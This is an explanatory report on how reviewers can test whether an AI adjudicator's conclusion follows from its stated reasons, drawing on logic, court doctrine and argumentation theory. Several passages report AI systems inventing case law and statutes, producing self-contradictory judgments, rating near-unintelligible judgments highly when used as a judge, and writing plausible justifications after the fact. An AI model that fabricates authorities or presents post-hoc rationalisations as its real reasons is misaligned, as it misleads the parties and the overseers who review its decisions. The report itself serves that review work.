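# Checking whether an AI decision's conclusion follows from its stated reasons

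## What is being checked when we ask whether a decision follows from its reasons?

An AI adjudicator is an AI system that decides a claim or dispute under rules, or drafts the decision for a person to sign. Its output normally consists of an outcome, such as an award of money or the refusal of a benefit, and stated reasons, which are the findings, rules and steps that are supposed to lead to that outcome. A reviewer who asks whether the outcome follows from the stated reasons is checking whether those reasons do lead to it. This is a narrower question than whether the outcome is right, and the reviewer can often answer it without hearing the case again.

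In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute resolution in the United States, introduced an AI arbitrator for low-value construction disputes that need no witnesses. *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) describes how the software reviews and summarises the parties' submissions, the parties check the summaries for accuracy, the software drafts an award, and a trained human arbitrator reviews and finalises it. The human arbitrator receives a draft that looks finished and has to decide whether its conclusion follows from its reasons. The losing party, an appeal body or an auditor may later face the same task.

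Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, divide the text using lawyers' standard four-part scheme: the issue, the rule that governs it, the application of the rule to the facts, and the conclusion. They point out that the scheme has no separate place for finding the facts, although much of a trial consists of doing so. They also explain that the intermediate steps matter because each one must be open to justification, so that the parties (through the appeal courts) and the public can scrutinise the result.

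### Three things a reviewer could examine

The published reasons are the easiest material to obtain for review, because the parties receive them. Checking them requires no access to the AI system, and the same methods work on a decision that a person wrote.

Language models draft these decisions, and many of them write out step-by-step working, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. The operator may show the reviewer all of this working, a summary of it, or none of it. The working can contain things that the published reasons leave out, such as an explanation that the model considered and dropped.

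The model produces both texts through a very large number of arithmetic operations, which turn the case file and everything written so far into the next fragment of text. This computation contains no sentences, so researchers who study it have to work out what the numbers represent before they can describe any part of it as a reason.

Logic applies directly to the two texts because only statements, not arrays of numbers, can contradict or follow from one another. A logical check therefore tests only the writing. It does not establish whether the writing is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the decision.

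### The logical vocabulary

Seven terms describe most of the ways reasons can support a conclusion or fail to support it. The examples all concern a library that fines borrowers for returning books late.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | A statement that a step of reasoning relies on | "This book came back on 4 May." |
| Entailment | The relation in which the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true | "Every book returned after 1 May incurs a fine" and "this book came back on 4 May" together entail "this book incurs a fine." |
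| Valid | The premises entail the conclusion | The argument just given is valid, even if the return date is wrong. |
| Sound | Valid, and the premises are true | The same argument is sound if the library has that rule and the book did come back on 4 May. |
| Non sequitur | A step whose conclusion is not supported by the premises given for it | "The book was late, so the borrower must have damaged it." |
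| Contradiction | Statements that cannot all be true together | "The book came back on 4 May" and "the book never came back." |
| Unstated premise | A statement the reasoning needs but does not contain | "It came back on 4 May, so it incurs a fine" needs the rule about 1 May. |

Validity concerns only the link between the reasons and the conclusion. If the librarian misread the date stamp and the book really came back on 30 April, the argument for the fine is still valid, but it is unsound because one of its premises is false. Showing that an argument fails also does not show that its conclusion is false. Someone who argues "the borrower is a student, so the book incurs a fine" has argued badly but may still be right about the fine.

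By the definition of validity, an argument whose premises contradict each other is valid whatever its conclusion, because there is no possible situation in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. A self-contradictory decision therefore entails both that the claim is refused and that it succeeds. A reviewer needs to find and resolve the contradictions first, because a finding of "valid" is worthless while any remain.

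Entailment is also a demanding standard that most findings of fact do not meet. A witness's account, for example, supports a finding without guaranteeing it. A step is not a non sequitur merely because it falls short of proof.

### A refused allowance

An invented decision shows these faults occurring together. A public authority pays a weekly allowance, and an applicant qualifies only if resident for 12 months at the date of application and earning below 400 a week. "Earning" covers income from any source. An AI adjudicator considers one woman's claim and gives the following reasons.

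- R1. She moved in on 3 March 2025 and applied on 10 April 2026.
- R2. Her payslips show 380 a week.
- R3. Her brother deposits 60 a week in her account.
- R4. So her income is 440 a week.
- R5. She had not been resident for 12 months when she applied.
- R6. She did not answer a letter, so her account that the deposits repay a loan is not credible.
- Outcome: claim refused.

The words "only if" make both conditions necessary, so failing either one is enough for refusal. The decision relies on both failures.

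On the residence ground, R5 and the rule together entail the refusal, so a reviewer who checked only that step would pass it. But R5 contradicts R1, since the period from 3 March 2025 to 10 April 2026 is thirteen months and a week. This assumes that her residence began the day she moved in and continued without a break, and nothing in the decision suggests otherwise. Logic alone cannot show which statement is wrong, so the residence ground cannot support the refusal until someone checks the tenancy papers and the application form.

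For the income ground, R4 correctly states that 380 plus 60 is 440. But R2 and R3 do not entail R4, because money arriving in an account is not necessarily income. The step needs the unstated premise that the brother's deposits are income. With that premise, R4 follows, and so does the refusal, because 440 is not below 400.

Real benefit rules give reason to doubt this premise. The Social Security Administration's *What is not income?*, part of the rules for a means-tested benefit in the United States, excludes money that a person receives as repayment of a loan, but counts any interest. The agency's *Proceeds of a Loan* (2003) limits this exclusion to bona fide loans, meaning those that are legally valid and made in good faith. If a loan is not bona fide, payments towards the principal count as the lender's income. Under rules like these, whether the applicant's 60 a week counted as income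 would depend on whether she really had lent her brother money.

That makes the decision depend heavily on R6, its weakest step. People fail to answer letters because the letter went astray, they were ill, or they did not understand what the sender wanted. The decision leaves out what the letter asked. If it asked for proof of the loan and she certainly received it, her silence would be some evidence against her account. As written, R6 gives very little reason to disbelieve her. It also comes last, although R4 needed the point settled two steps earlier. Even with a good reason to reject her account, the decision would still need a rule under which unexplained deposits from a relative count as income.

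So the reviewer can conclude only that the refusal follows if the deposits count as income, which the stated reasons do not establish. If the deposits are loan repayments, her income is 380, the dates in R1 put her past 12 months, and neither ground for refusal holds. Even then, the rule as quoted would not prove that she qualifies, because "only if" introduces requirements she must meet and there could be others.

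### Good logic from a false premise

The faults in the allowance decision are visible, or nearly visible, in its text. But a false premise may be impossible to detect from a decision's text alone, and a South African labour dispute from 2026 is a clear example.

Six former South African Post Office employees brought unfair dismissal claims to the country's labour arbitration body, the Commission for Conciliation, Mediation and Arbitration (CCMA). The Post Office was in business rescue, a procedure for financially distressed companies during which the Companies Act bars legal proceedings against them. In August 2026 a commissioner nevertheless ruled that the claims could go to arbitration. Broughton (2026) reports in *Labour Court slams CCMA commissioner for relying on AI hallucination* that the commissioner treated a 2023 judgment as decisive. According to the ruling, that judgment established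 that business rescue neither suspends labour legislation nor closes the statutory route for resolving disputes.

The ruling's conclusion follows from its premises, but the judgment it relies on does not exist. It reasons that a binding judgment permits such claims during business rescue, that the Post Office is in business rescue, and that these are such claims, so they may proceed. The citation belonged to a case about immigration and spousal visas. Acting Judge Sean Snyman inferred that the commissioner, who was human, had relied on AI and had not checked the result. In October 2026 the Labour Court stopped the arbitration and called the ruling a "nullity", though the full review of the ruling is still to come.

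That ruling would have passed a check of logic alone. A check that each premise is grounded in the case file, the law or an earlier established step would have caught the error. Snyman said that an arbitrator who uses AI for research must verify that the judgment exists, then read it to see whether it decided what the AI attributes to it. Another South African case of 2026, a dispute over children's schooling, shows why both steps matter. The judgment under appeal cited one fictitious case, and it also correctly cited a real case for a passage that did not appear in it. Looking up the citations would have exposed the fictitious case but not the missing passage.

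The schooling case also shows that a conclusion can be correct even when false premises make the reasoning behind it unsound. Wright (2026), in *FJL v TGO*, upheld the order and declined to consider the question of AI. Judge Ingrid Opperman agreed with the order but not with Wright's reasons for upholding it. She made no finding that the original judge had used AI, though she thought AI use the most plausible explanation for the fictitious case. She then decided the matter afresh under existing law and reached the same result.

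The Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award in which every legal citation was a hallucination, meaning that a language model had made it up. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes this as the first publicly reported annulment of an award over AI-generated reasoning. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* adds that the invented authorities were central to the arbitrator's reasoning. The court concluded that the arbitrator had in effect delegated the decision, and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. That ground concerns who made the decision, which is a separate question from whether the premises were true.

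### What examiners found in AI-written judgments

These court cases came to light because someone looked up a citation, so they show little about other aspects of the reasoning in AI-written decisions. A Polish experiment provides more direct evidence. Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts, and candidates for membership sit an exam that includes writing a judgment on a set of facts in 120 minutes. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, entered three language models for the 2025 exam. The researchers did not know the case beforehand, kept to the candidates' time limits and submitted whatever a single run produced. The models could search past rulings and a commentary on the procurement statute, while the human candidates had to rely on memory.

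The official examining committee marked the judgments out of 100. A pass required 50 points and no fundamental errors. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 37, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet scored 30, and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, scored 8. None earned any points for its use of legal provisions, a category worth 30 points.

The committee found faults much like those in the allowance decision. Bielik's ruling on costs was inconsistent with its justification, and its judgment was dated earlier than the appeal it was deciding. Claude reached a largely correct result through flawed reasoning, with sections that contradicted themselves. GPT-4.1 misidentified the legal issue, created a problem that was not in the facts, and drew wrong conclusions from rulings only loosely connected to the case. Some premises were also ungrounded, including citations of statutory articles that do not exist.

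This evidence comes from three texts on one case. The committee knew that machines had written them, which may have affected its marking, although its members maintained that the texts were so much worse than the human ones that knowing made no difference. Karp and colleagues acknowledge that they worked closely with only one legal practitioner and did not train any of the models specifically for Polish law. Most importantly, newer models have since replaced the 2025 models they tested. The experiment shows that AI-written judgments have contained contradictions, unsupported steps and invented law, but we can't use its scores to estimate how often current systems make these errors.

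On a first reading, the committee took the texts for legally valid work. The examiners noted that GPT-4.1's judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully." GPT-4o did much worse as an LLM judge, a language model asked to assess a text. The researchers gave it the same three judgments, along with the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. It awarded 88 points to GPT-4.1, 90 to Claude and 85 to Bielik, whose judgment the committee had found close to unintelligible.

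## What do courts treat as a break in a decision-maker's reasoning?

For decades, courts have closely examined the reasons public bodies give, without taking over their decisions. In judicial review, the court asks whether the body acted lawfully and reasoned properly. If the reasoning fails, the court usually sends the matter back, and the body may reach the same outcome again for better reasons. A person reviewing an AI adjudicator's decision has much the same job, so the faults that courts look for can serve as working criteria.

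The judgments that set out these tests concern decisions by human officials. The South African and Quebec rulings involved AI, but the issues were invented authorities and who had really made the decision, not whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Applying the tests to AI-drafted reasons is therefore an argument by analogy, and it leaves open whether AI-generated text counts as reasons at all. 11KBW, a London barristers' chambers, reports that in *Pan v Minister of National Security* (2024) the Privy Council held reasons given voluntarily to the same standards as reasons the law requires. This supports the analogy, because an operator could not easily argue that its system's reasons should be judged more leniently because the law did not require them.

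### The logical bridge

In the United States, an administrative law judge (ALJ) within the Social Security Administration hears disputed claims for disability benefits. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, requires the ALJ to build an "accurate and logical bridge" from the evidence to the conclusion. Krause (2024), in *Recent Cases of Interest*, counted at least five decisions issued within the circuit in less than a month that referred to the bridge, and found that the Fourth Circuit had used the phrase too.

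Hortansia Lothridge's claim is an example of a missing bridge. She had several mental health conditions as well as chronic pain, and the ALJ found that she had "moderate" limitations in concentration, persistence and pace. She only sometimes finished what she started, and she needed questions repeated at her hearing. A few pages later, the ALJ assessed what work she could still do and restricted her to simple tasks with limited contact with other people, but said nothing about staying on task.

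An expert on jobs testified that a person with those restrictions could work as a garment sorter, mail clerk or photocopier operator, but would have to stay on task for at least 90% of the workday and could miss only one day a month. The ALJ refused benefits on the ground that Lothridge could do these jobs, without ever deciding whether she could meet those two requirements.

In *Hortansia Lothridge v. Andrew Saul*, Hamilton (2021) sent a disability claim back to the administrative law judge (ALJ), who had found that Lothridge had moderate limitations but could stay on task for 90% of the day. Hamilton described these findings as apparently inconsistent, a kind of mismatch that software can now flag in disability decisions. They do not strictly contradict each other, because someone with moderate limitations might still stay on task that long, but the decision needed that premise and never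 stated it. The ALJ did note that Lothridge was generally cooperative and could do simple arithmetic, but Hamilton wrote that this had "little or no apparent bearing" on whether she could keep going for a whole workday. One psychologist's opinion might have supported the ALJ's assessment, but the ALJ could not rely on it after giving it "little to no weight".

Hamilton also found that the ALJ had used the evidence selectively. The ALJ cited Lothridge's report that she drove, prepared meals and looked after her children, but left out the pain, frequent breaks and dependence on her children that she described in the same report. A reviewer who read only the decision would have missed the omission.

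The court required enough reasoning for a reader to see whether the ALJ had taken all of Lothridge's limitations into account. It did not require any particular form of words or a discussion of every piece of evidence, and it did not find that Lothridge was disabled.

### Canada's list of faults

The fullest catalogue of bad reasoning comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), which sets out how Canadian courts decide whether an administrative decision is reasonable. The Court separated failures of logic inside the reasoning from decisions that are untenable in light of the facts and the law. On the internal side, a decision is unreasonable in any of these situations:

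- The reasons, read as a whole, reveal no rational chain of analysis, or reveal an irrational one.
- The conclusion cannot follow from the analysis.
- Even with the case record to hand, a reader cannot understand the reasoning on a critical point.

The Court added that clear fallacies may call a decision's logic into question, and it named four. The library from the earlier examples can illustrate them.

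| Fault | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | The argument assumes what it is meant to establish | "The fine is due because the borrower owes it." |
| False dilemma | The argument treats two options as the only ones | "She lost the book or stole it. She did not lose it, so she stole it." |
| Unfounded generalisation | The argument draws a broad claim from too little | "Two students returned books late, so students always do." |
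| Absurd premise | The argument starts from something no sensible person would accept | "Books sometimes come back before anyone borrows them, so these dates are in order." |

Only the generalisation is plainly a non sequitur. A circular argument is valid in the logician's sense, because a statement always entails itself. A false dilemma is valid too, because the conclusion would follow if those were the only two options. A valid argument can also start from an absurd premise. So a reviewer who tested only for validity would pass much of what the Canadian court would object to.

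Under the same judgment, reasonableness review is not a "line-by-line treasure hunt for error", and judges should not hold officials to the standards of academic logicians. The challenger has to show a flaw that is central or significant enough to make the decision unreasonable, not just a "minor misstep". In an allowance decision, for example, a misdated letter would normally be minor, but a misdated house move could decide the case.

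Canadian courts also read the reasons alongside the record before finding a gap, because the parties may have conceded the missing point, or the official may have followed a settled line of decisions that nobody challenged. But the Supreme Court of Canada considered it unacceptable for a decision-maker to give someone inadequate reasons and then defend the decision with internal records that the person could not see. By the same principle, an operator could not cure a gap in an AI adjudicator's published reasons by pointing to an undisclosed chain of thought.

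### England: a question nobody asked

English judges distinguish an irrational outcome from an irrational process of reasoning. Mr Justice Chamberlain restated the law in *KP*, a 2025 case, saying that the reasoning should contain "no logical error or critical gap". He also quoted an earlier judge's test of whether the conclusion follows from the evidence or depends on an unexplained leap. 11KBW reports that the Court of Appeal has since called his analysis "compelling".

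Keyser (2025), in *BDH, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Lambeth*, applied that test to a council's treatment of a 15-year-old autistic girl. The council had been paying for 30 hours of care a week. Its children's services department had three teams: one for children with severe disabilities, one for families where a child was at risk, and one that gave carers short breaks. Each team in turn decided that she did not qualify for its service. The council then ended the payments, and a manager explained that with no team involved there was "no one to monitor the package". Two later assessments did not restore the payments or directly address whether she needed them.

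Each team may well have been right about its own criteria, and nobody disputed this. The problem was the step from "no team will take her" to "she has no need for paid care", which works only if every child who needs paid care qualifies for one of the three teams. The council's own policy suggested otherwise, since it listed direct payments among the support available to children with moderate disabilities. When Keyser pressed the council's barrister on this, the barrister suggested that the entry might have been a mistake.

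Keyser ordered a new assessment but added that the council might properly reach the same result. The case shows that a decision-maker can make a series of correct findings and still answer the wrong question. An AI adjudicator that works through a checklist of categories could easily make this error, because each entry would be sound when read alone.

A decision-maker can also err by relying on a point it has already rejected. Solicitors Journal's *R (Halliday) v Parole Board* describes a successful challenge to a panel that relied heavily on matters that were untrue or that it had expressly discounted. The court treated this as a demonstrable flaw in reasoning.

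How closely an English court examines a decision depends partly on what is at stake. Public Law for Everyone's *KP v Foreign Secretary* (2025) explains that the judge, Chamberlain, tied the level of scrutiny to the gravity of the consequences, whether or not the person had a legal right to what the government refused. The claimant was a Sri Lankan man with a history of attempted suicide who was held on the remote island of Diego Garcia. The government would not admit him to the United Kingdom. His life and health were at risk, so the court applied its stricter standard. He still lost, largely because the decision depended on predicting whether a third country would take him, and the court respected the Foreign Office's experience in such matters.

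Keyser was wary of applying the stricter standard to every decision with serious effects, and found the council's reasoning inadequate without relying on that standard. The courts' respect for experience is harder to extend to AI. A court gives an experienced department the benefit of the doubt because of its track record in the field. Fluent, confident text from a language model is not evidence of a track record, so an operator who wants the same latitude should have to show how well the system performs on that kind of judgment.

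### Australia: must the outcome be illogical too?

Australian judges have disagreed about whether an illogical step is enough to undo a decision. The leading case, *Minister for Immigration and Citizenship v SZMDS* (2010), concerned a man who sought protection in Australia because he feared persecution in Pakistan if people there learned that he was gay. According to Crennan and Bell's joint judgment, a tribunal disbelieved him because he had spent three weeks in Pakistan in 2007 before travelling to Australia and had not claimed asylum while visiting the United Kingdom in 2006.

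A Federal Court judge found this illogical. The man feared exposure, but the tribunal never explained how a short visit would have exposed him when he controlled the information. When he travelled to Britain, he had a good life and a relationship to go back to in the United Arab Emirates, so he had no reason to seek asylum. In this report's terms, the tribunal's inference needed the unstated premise that a person with this fear would avoid even a brief visit home.

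The High Court nevertheless let the tribunal's decision stand, by three judges to two. Chami and Moss (2023) describe the split in *Judicial review for irrationality or illogicality*. Crennan and Bell, in the majority, held that illogicality invalidates a decision only if no rational or logical decision-maker could have reached the same decision on the same evidence. The two dissenting judges thought it was enough that the tribunal had based a critical finding on an inference without logical support. Lower courts later applied both approaches. In *Masi-Haini* (2023), a full bench of the Federal Court favoured Crennan and Bell's, although it did not need to settle the point to decide the case. Chami and Moss, who write for a law firm and address government decision-makers, welcome this as a restraint on challenges, but acknowledge that it casts doubt on several earlier rulings that took the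 other approach.

The two approaches could give different results for the allowance refusal. Under the dissenters' approach, the gap between the brother's deposits and R4's finding of income could invalidate the refusal, since the income ground depends on that step. Under Crennan and Bell's, the refusal would survive if a rational official could have concluded from the same file that the deposits were income. Their approach protects defensible decisions that are badly argued, so a court's decision not to intervene doesn't prove that the reasoning was good. A reviewer checking whether the conclusion follows from the stated reasons has to use the dissenters' approach.

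### When a defect makes no difference

In *Liapis v. Bisignano* (July 2026, reproduced on FindLaw), the Seventh Circuit found much wrong with an administrative law judge's (ALJ's) reasoning but upheld the decision. Dimitrios Liapis had bipolar disorder and chronic pain, and a psychologist, Mark Pushkash, reported that his ability to concentrate and persist at work would be "markedly impaired". The ALJ discounted this opinion partly because Pushkash had seen Liapis only once, but the four other doctors whose opinions the ALJ accepted had also seen him only once. The ALJ also objected that a psychologist had no expertise in physical pain, despite having accepted another psychologist's view on the same subject. The court called this inconsistent treatment "illogical".

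The court considered the errors harmless because it could "predict with great confidence" that the ALJ would refuse the claim again. It gave two main reasons. First, the agency's rules on mental disorders require a marked limitation in two of four areas of functioning, or an extreme limitation in one. Pushkash's opinion, even if the ALJ accepted all of it, supported only one marked limitation. Second, the court thought the opinions of the other four doctors, who considered Liapis capable of routine unskilled work, would outweigh Pushkash's.

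The argument from the rule is much the stronger of the two. Even if the disputed opinion is accepted, Liapis still falls short, so there is no need to guess how anyone would weigh the evidence. But the rule applies only when the agency compares a claimant's condition with its list of disabling impairments. Lothridge won her appeal on the later question of what work she could do, and she had only moderate limitations. On that question, the finding in *Liapis* that the error was harmless depends on the court's prediction about the doctors, which is less secure.

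The method is easy to apply to R5 in the allowance decision, the finding that the applicant had not been resident for 12 months. If the dates in R1 are right, R5 is false, and the reviewer should strike it out and see what remains. The income ground remains, but its premise about the deposits is still unproved. Nobody could predict with great confidence that a proper reconsideration would end in refusal, so the error in R5 is not harmless.

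The mistake in R5 would not matter if the facts were slightly different. If her payslips alone had shown 440 a week, the refusal would follow from her earnings, whatever her date of arrival. If the tenancy papers showed that she had actually moved in on 3 May 2025, she would have been resident for only eleven months, and the error would be in R1.

Testing errors one at a time can mislead a reviewer. The reviewer might excuse R5 because the income ground supports the refusal anyway, then excuse the gap in R4 because the residence ground supports it anyway. Each excuse would then rely on a ground that is itself faulty. The reviewer has to remove all the doubtful steps together and check whether the outcome still follows from the rest.

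Under a similar rule in England, a court may refuse a remedy if the error made no substantial difference to the outcome. Mondaq's *Public law case update Q4 2025* reports a Court of Appeal ruling that a lower judge had misused this rule by straying into the merits of a discretionary decision. Judges should focus on how the error affected the decision-making that actually took place, and avoid second-guessing decisions that nobody has made. Lambeth council raised the rule in the autistic girl's case but still had to reassess her.

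### Reasons supplied afterwards

The agency's lawyers defended the decision in Lothridge's case by suggesting that the ALJ, in imposing no further restrictions, had implicitly rejected the evidence about her concentration. Hamilton refused to consider this argument, citing *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*, a 1943 US Supreme Court decision. The *Chenery* principle confines a reviewing court to the grounds the decision-maker gave. As Krause explains, this is why the ALJ has to build the logical bridge and the agency's lawyers cannot build it later.

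English courts are a little more flexible. *The age of reasons* (Dobson, 2007) summarises the principles a judge drew in 2001 from *Ermakov*, a 1996 case against Westminster City Council, and from other rulings. Where a statute requires reasons to accompany the decision, a court will accept later ones only in exceptional circumstances, if at all. In other cases it considers whether the new reasons fit the original ones, how late they came, and whether someone may have composed them to defend the result. It is especially careful once legal proceedings have begun.

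Judges worry that reasons given after a decision may not be the ones behind it, as a 2007 case described by Dobson shows. A fire authority had dismissed firefighters for using their positions for private gain. On appeal, the government reduced the penalties "in the interests of justice", and gave fuller reasons only a year later, after the authority had brought its challenge. The judge did not doubt the honesty of the witness who gave these reasons, but he quashed the decisions because he could not be sure that they had been the actual reasons at the time.

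That uncertainty is worse with a language model, which can write a plausible justification for an outcome on request. If a reviewer asks why it treated the brother's deposits as income, the model writes new text after the refusal, with the refusal already in its input. That text may be a good argument, but it does not establish that the refusal originally depended on it.

A reviewer can sensibly write out the premise "the brother's deposits are income" to show what R4 lacks. But a reviewer who treats the decision as though it had contained that premise settles a disputed fact against the applicant when nobody has properly decided it. The safest way to reason about harmless error is to assume the disputed point in the losing party's favor and check whether they still lose.

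A court can properly fill some gaps in a decision's reasoning. In *Vavilov*, the Supreme Court of Canada approved an earlier judge's remark that courts may "connect the dots on the page" where the lines are easy to draw. If the allowance decision had omitted the sum of 380 and 60, any reader could have worked it out, but no reader could work out the character of the deposits in the same way.

An arbitrator who receives an AI draft under the American Arbitration Association's scheme has not yet issued a decision, so correcting the draft is part of making the decision rather than defending it afterwards. But the arbitrator has to decide the missing point on the evidence and be prepared for the outcome to change. In the allowance case, that would mean asking the applicant for proof of the loan before writing about whether the money was income.

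## When do reasons that fall short of proof still support a conclusion?

A reviewer who required the reasons to guarantee the conclusion at every step would fail almost every decision based on evidence, including the good ones. A landlord's letter does not guarantee that a tenant moved in on the stated date, and a doctor's report does not guarantee that the patient is unfit for work.

Steps that rely on evidence short of proof are defeasible inferences, which support a conclusion but can stop supporting it when new information arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls such arguments "rationally compelling but not deductively valid". It credits the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart with pointing out, in 1949, how much the law relies on them. A judge has to decide using only the facts that the two sides present, which are incomplete.

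Adding a premise to a valid argument never makes it invalid, but adding one to a defeasible argument can remove its support for the conclusion. A reviewer can therefore check validity from the text of a decision alone, but also needs the case file to judge a defeasible step, because the decision may have left out a fact that defeats it.

### The rule behind a step

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin asked what people must produce when someone challenges their claim. If the challenger asks "What have you got to go on?", they must produce data, meaning particular facts. The challenger may also ask "How do you get there?", which calls for a warrant, a general statement that permits the step from this kind of data to this kind of claim. More facts will not answer that second question.

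In Toulmin's example, the claim that Harry is a British subject is supported by a datum, that he was born in Bermuda, and a warrant, that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. Because the warrant has exceptions, the claim needs a qualifier such as "presumably". *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) describes two further parts of the scheme, rebuttals and backing. A rebuttal is a circumstance that would set the warrant aside, such as Harry having become an American. Backing is whatever shows that the warrant holds, here the law on nationality.

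The allowance decision gives a datum (the brother deposits 60 a week in the claimant's account) and a claim (the deposits are income), but no warrant connecting them. The authority might have assumed that regular payments into a claimant's account may be treated as income. An obvious rebuttal is that the payments repay a loan.

Writing out the warrant shows the reviewer what backing to ask for. If the warrant is a regulation that requires officials to presume that deposits are income, the reviewer can look it up. If it is a belief that such deposits are usually income, the reviewer needs evidence of how often they are.

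Toulmin also distinguished a datum from the absence of an exception. As Verheij explains, Harry's birth in Bermuda is enough to create the presumption that he is a British subject, while the fact that his parents were not foreigners only removes one possible objection. The distinction helps a reviewer decide what a decision may leave out. The authority did not have to rule out every possible innocent explanation for the deposit, but once the applicant said the money repaid a loan, it had to address that explanation.

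### Questions that a step has to survive

Many defeasible steps follow familiar patterns. Argumentation theorists call these patterns argument schemes and give each one a set of critical questions. Walton (2005), in *Justification of Argumentation Schemes*, uses expert opinion as the main example. If someone is an expert in a field, asserts a statement, and the statement belongs to that field, then we may plausibly take the statement to be true. Six questions test the inference:

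- How credible is this person as an expert?
- Is the person an expert in the field that the statement belongs to?
- What exactly did the person say that implies the statement?
- Is the person personally reliable?
- Do other experts agree?
- Does the opinion have evidence behind it?

In Walton's account, asking one of these questions suspends the argument until whoever relies on the expert gives a satisfactory answer.

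The questions also make uneven treatment easier to see. The administrative law judge in *Liapis* asked a proper question about one psychologist's field but erred by not asking the same question about the other psychologist's.

A reviewer can turn the doubts about R6 and the unanswered letter into similar questions, such as whether the letter reached the applicant and whether an honest person in her position would probably have replied. The decision contains no answer to either. Walton also sets out a scheme and questions for testimony in a separate book, *Witness Testimony Evidence*.

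Some logicians would object that ordinary deductive logic can already handle such reasons. Walton considers a textbook argument that predicts a man's acquittal from two premises: he has a good lawyer, and if he has a good lawyer, he will be acquitted. Logic textbooks treat this argument as valid, so if he has a good lawyer and is still convicted, the second premise must have been false. Walton prefers to read that premise as a rule with exceptions, since the other side may have a better lawyer or overwhelming evidence. The textbook reading puts the doubt in the premise and Walton's puts it in the step to the conclusion, but a reviewer has to investigate the same exceptions under both. The textbook reading is more convenient for a logic solver, which needs the exceptions written into the formulas.

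A more practical weakness is that nobody has shown the lists of questions to be complete, so a step could pass every question and still fail for a reason not on the list. Walton derived the schemes from collections of real arguments and acknowledges that no accepted system yet exists for proving them correct.

### Evidence against the conclusion and evidence against the link

John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* uses swans to illustrate two ways that information can defeat an inference. Someone who has seen many white swans concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then reports that some are not. His report is a rebutting defeater, because it gives a reason to think the conclusion is false. Simon, a reliable acquaintance, then warns that Herbert is incompetent. This warning is an undercutting defeater, because it means Herbert's report no longer supports the claim that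 some swans are not white. It gives no reason to think that claim is false, since even an incompetent ornithologist may be right by accident.

In the allowance case, a bank record showing that the brother had never received any money from the applicant would be evidence against the loan itself. Her silence, which R6 cites, could at most damage her credibility and so make her statement weaker evidence that there was a loan.

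The decision treats a discredited explanation as proof of the opposite, but rejecting it does not provide evidence for the alternative. A reviewer should check for this error wherever a decision rejects a witness's account and immediately finds the contrary.

### Working out which arguments survive

Once arguments attack other arguments, it becomes hard to keep track of which ones still hold. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gave an exact method. It needs only a list of arguments and a record of which attacks which. For the allowance decision, the list is:

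- A: The deposits are income, because regular payments into an account usually are.
- B: The deposits repay a loan, because the applicant says so. This attacks A.
- C: Her account is not credible, because she did not answer a letter. This attacks B.
- D: The letter went to an old address, so her silence means nothing. This attacks C.

An argument is acceptable relative to a set of arguments if the set attacks everything that attacks the argument. In the cautious version of Dung's method, the reviewer starts with an empty set and adds every argument that nothing attacks. The reviewer then adds every argument that is acceptable relative to the set, and repeats this step until it adds nothing new. Dung calls the result the grounded extension.

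| Round | Accepted if D is unknown | Accepted if D is known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, because nothing attacks it | D, because nothing attacks it |
| 2 | C and A, because C attacks B, the only attacker of A | D and B, because D attacks C, the only attacker of B |
| 3 | No change, so A stands | No change, so A falls: B attacks it, and no accepted argument attacks B |

Whether the income ground stands therefore depends on the address on one letter, although that address has nothing to do with the deposits. Further evidence could reverse the result again. If the authority showed that she had collected the letter from her old address, that argument would attack D, and C and A would both be accepted again.

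These arguments form a line with no loops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in such cases, Dung's different methods of choosing which arguments survive all give the same answer. When arguments form a loop, the methods can give different answers. Dung's example is Richard Nixon, who was a Republican, which suggests that he was not a pacifist, and a Quaker, which suggests that he was. Each argument attacks the other, so the cautious method accepts neither. A bolder method allows a reasoner to accept either one, but not both.

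When two equally reliable people disagree about whether it is raining, Pollock reaches the cautious result that we should form no belief about the weather. An adjudicator still has to decide the claim, so they need a rule for who loses when the evidence is balanced. The allowance case might contain a loop, because someone could argue that A attacks B as much as B attacks A. If so, the cautious method would accept only D once D is known. Neither the loan nor the income would be proved, so the refusal would depend on which side had to prove its point.

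Dung deliberately left the content of each argument out of his method. C therefore counts fully against B, even though an unanswered letter is weak evidence of dishonesty, and A is included whether or not its claim about regular payments has any support. The method only works out what follows from a set of attacks, so the reviewer must first decide whether each argument is good enough to include and each attack strong enough to count.

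### How doubt builds up over a chain

A conclusion also becomes less secure when it depends on several defeasible steps. Suppose a conclusion follows if ten findings are all true, and each finding is 95% likely. If the findings are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

Findings in one case are rarely independent, since several may rely on the same witness. Even so, if each of ten findings has a 0.95 probability of being true, the probability that all ten are true must lie between 0.50 and 0.95. It is highest when the findings are either all true or all false. It is lowest when no two findings can be false together, because the ten separate 5% chances of error then add up to 50%.

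The 95% might instead mean that each finding is 95% likely given that all the earlier ones are true. In that case the probability that all ten are true is exactly 0.95 to the tenth power, whether or not the findings are independent. A reviewer needs to know which of these probabilities an AI system's confidence scores represent.

The conclusion can be more likely than the whole chain, because it may be true even when a finding is false. Suppose the chain has a 0.60 chance of being entirely true, and the conclusion would still be true in half of the remaining cases. The conclusion's probability is then 0.60 plus half of 0.40, or 0.80. For example, if the allowance applicant's deposits were loan repayments, she might still have undeclared wages that took her over the limit. But that would be a different reason for refusal, and the authority would have to establish it. The 0.60 is therefore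 the measure of how well the stated reasons support the conclusion, since the 0.80 includes the chance that it is true for some other reason.

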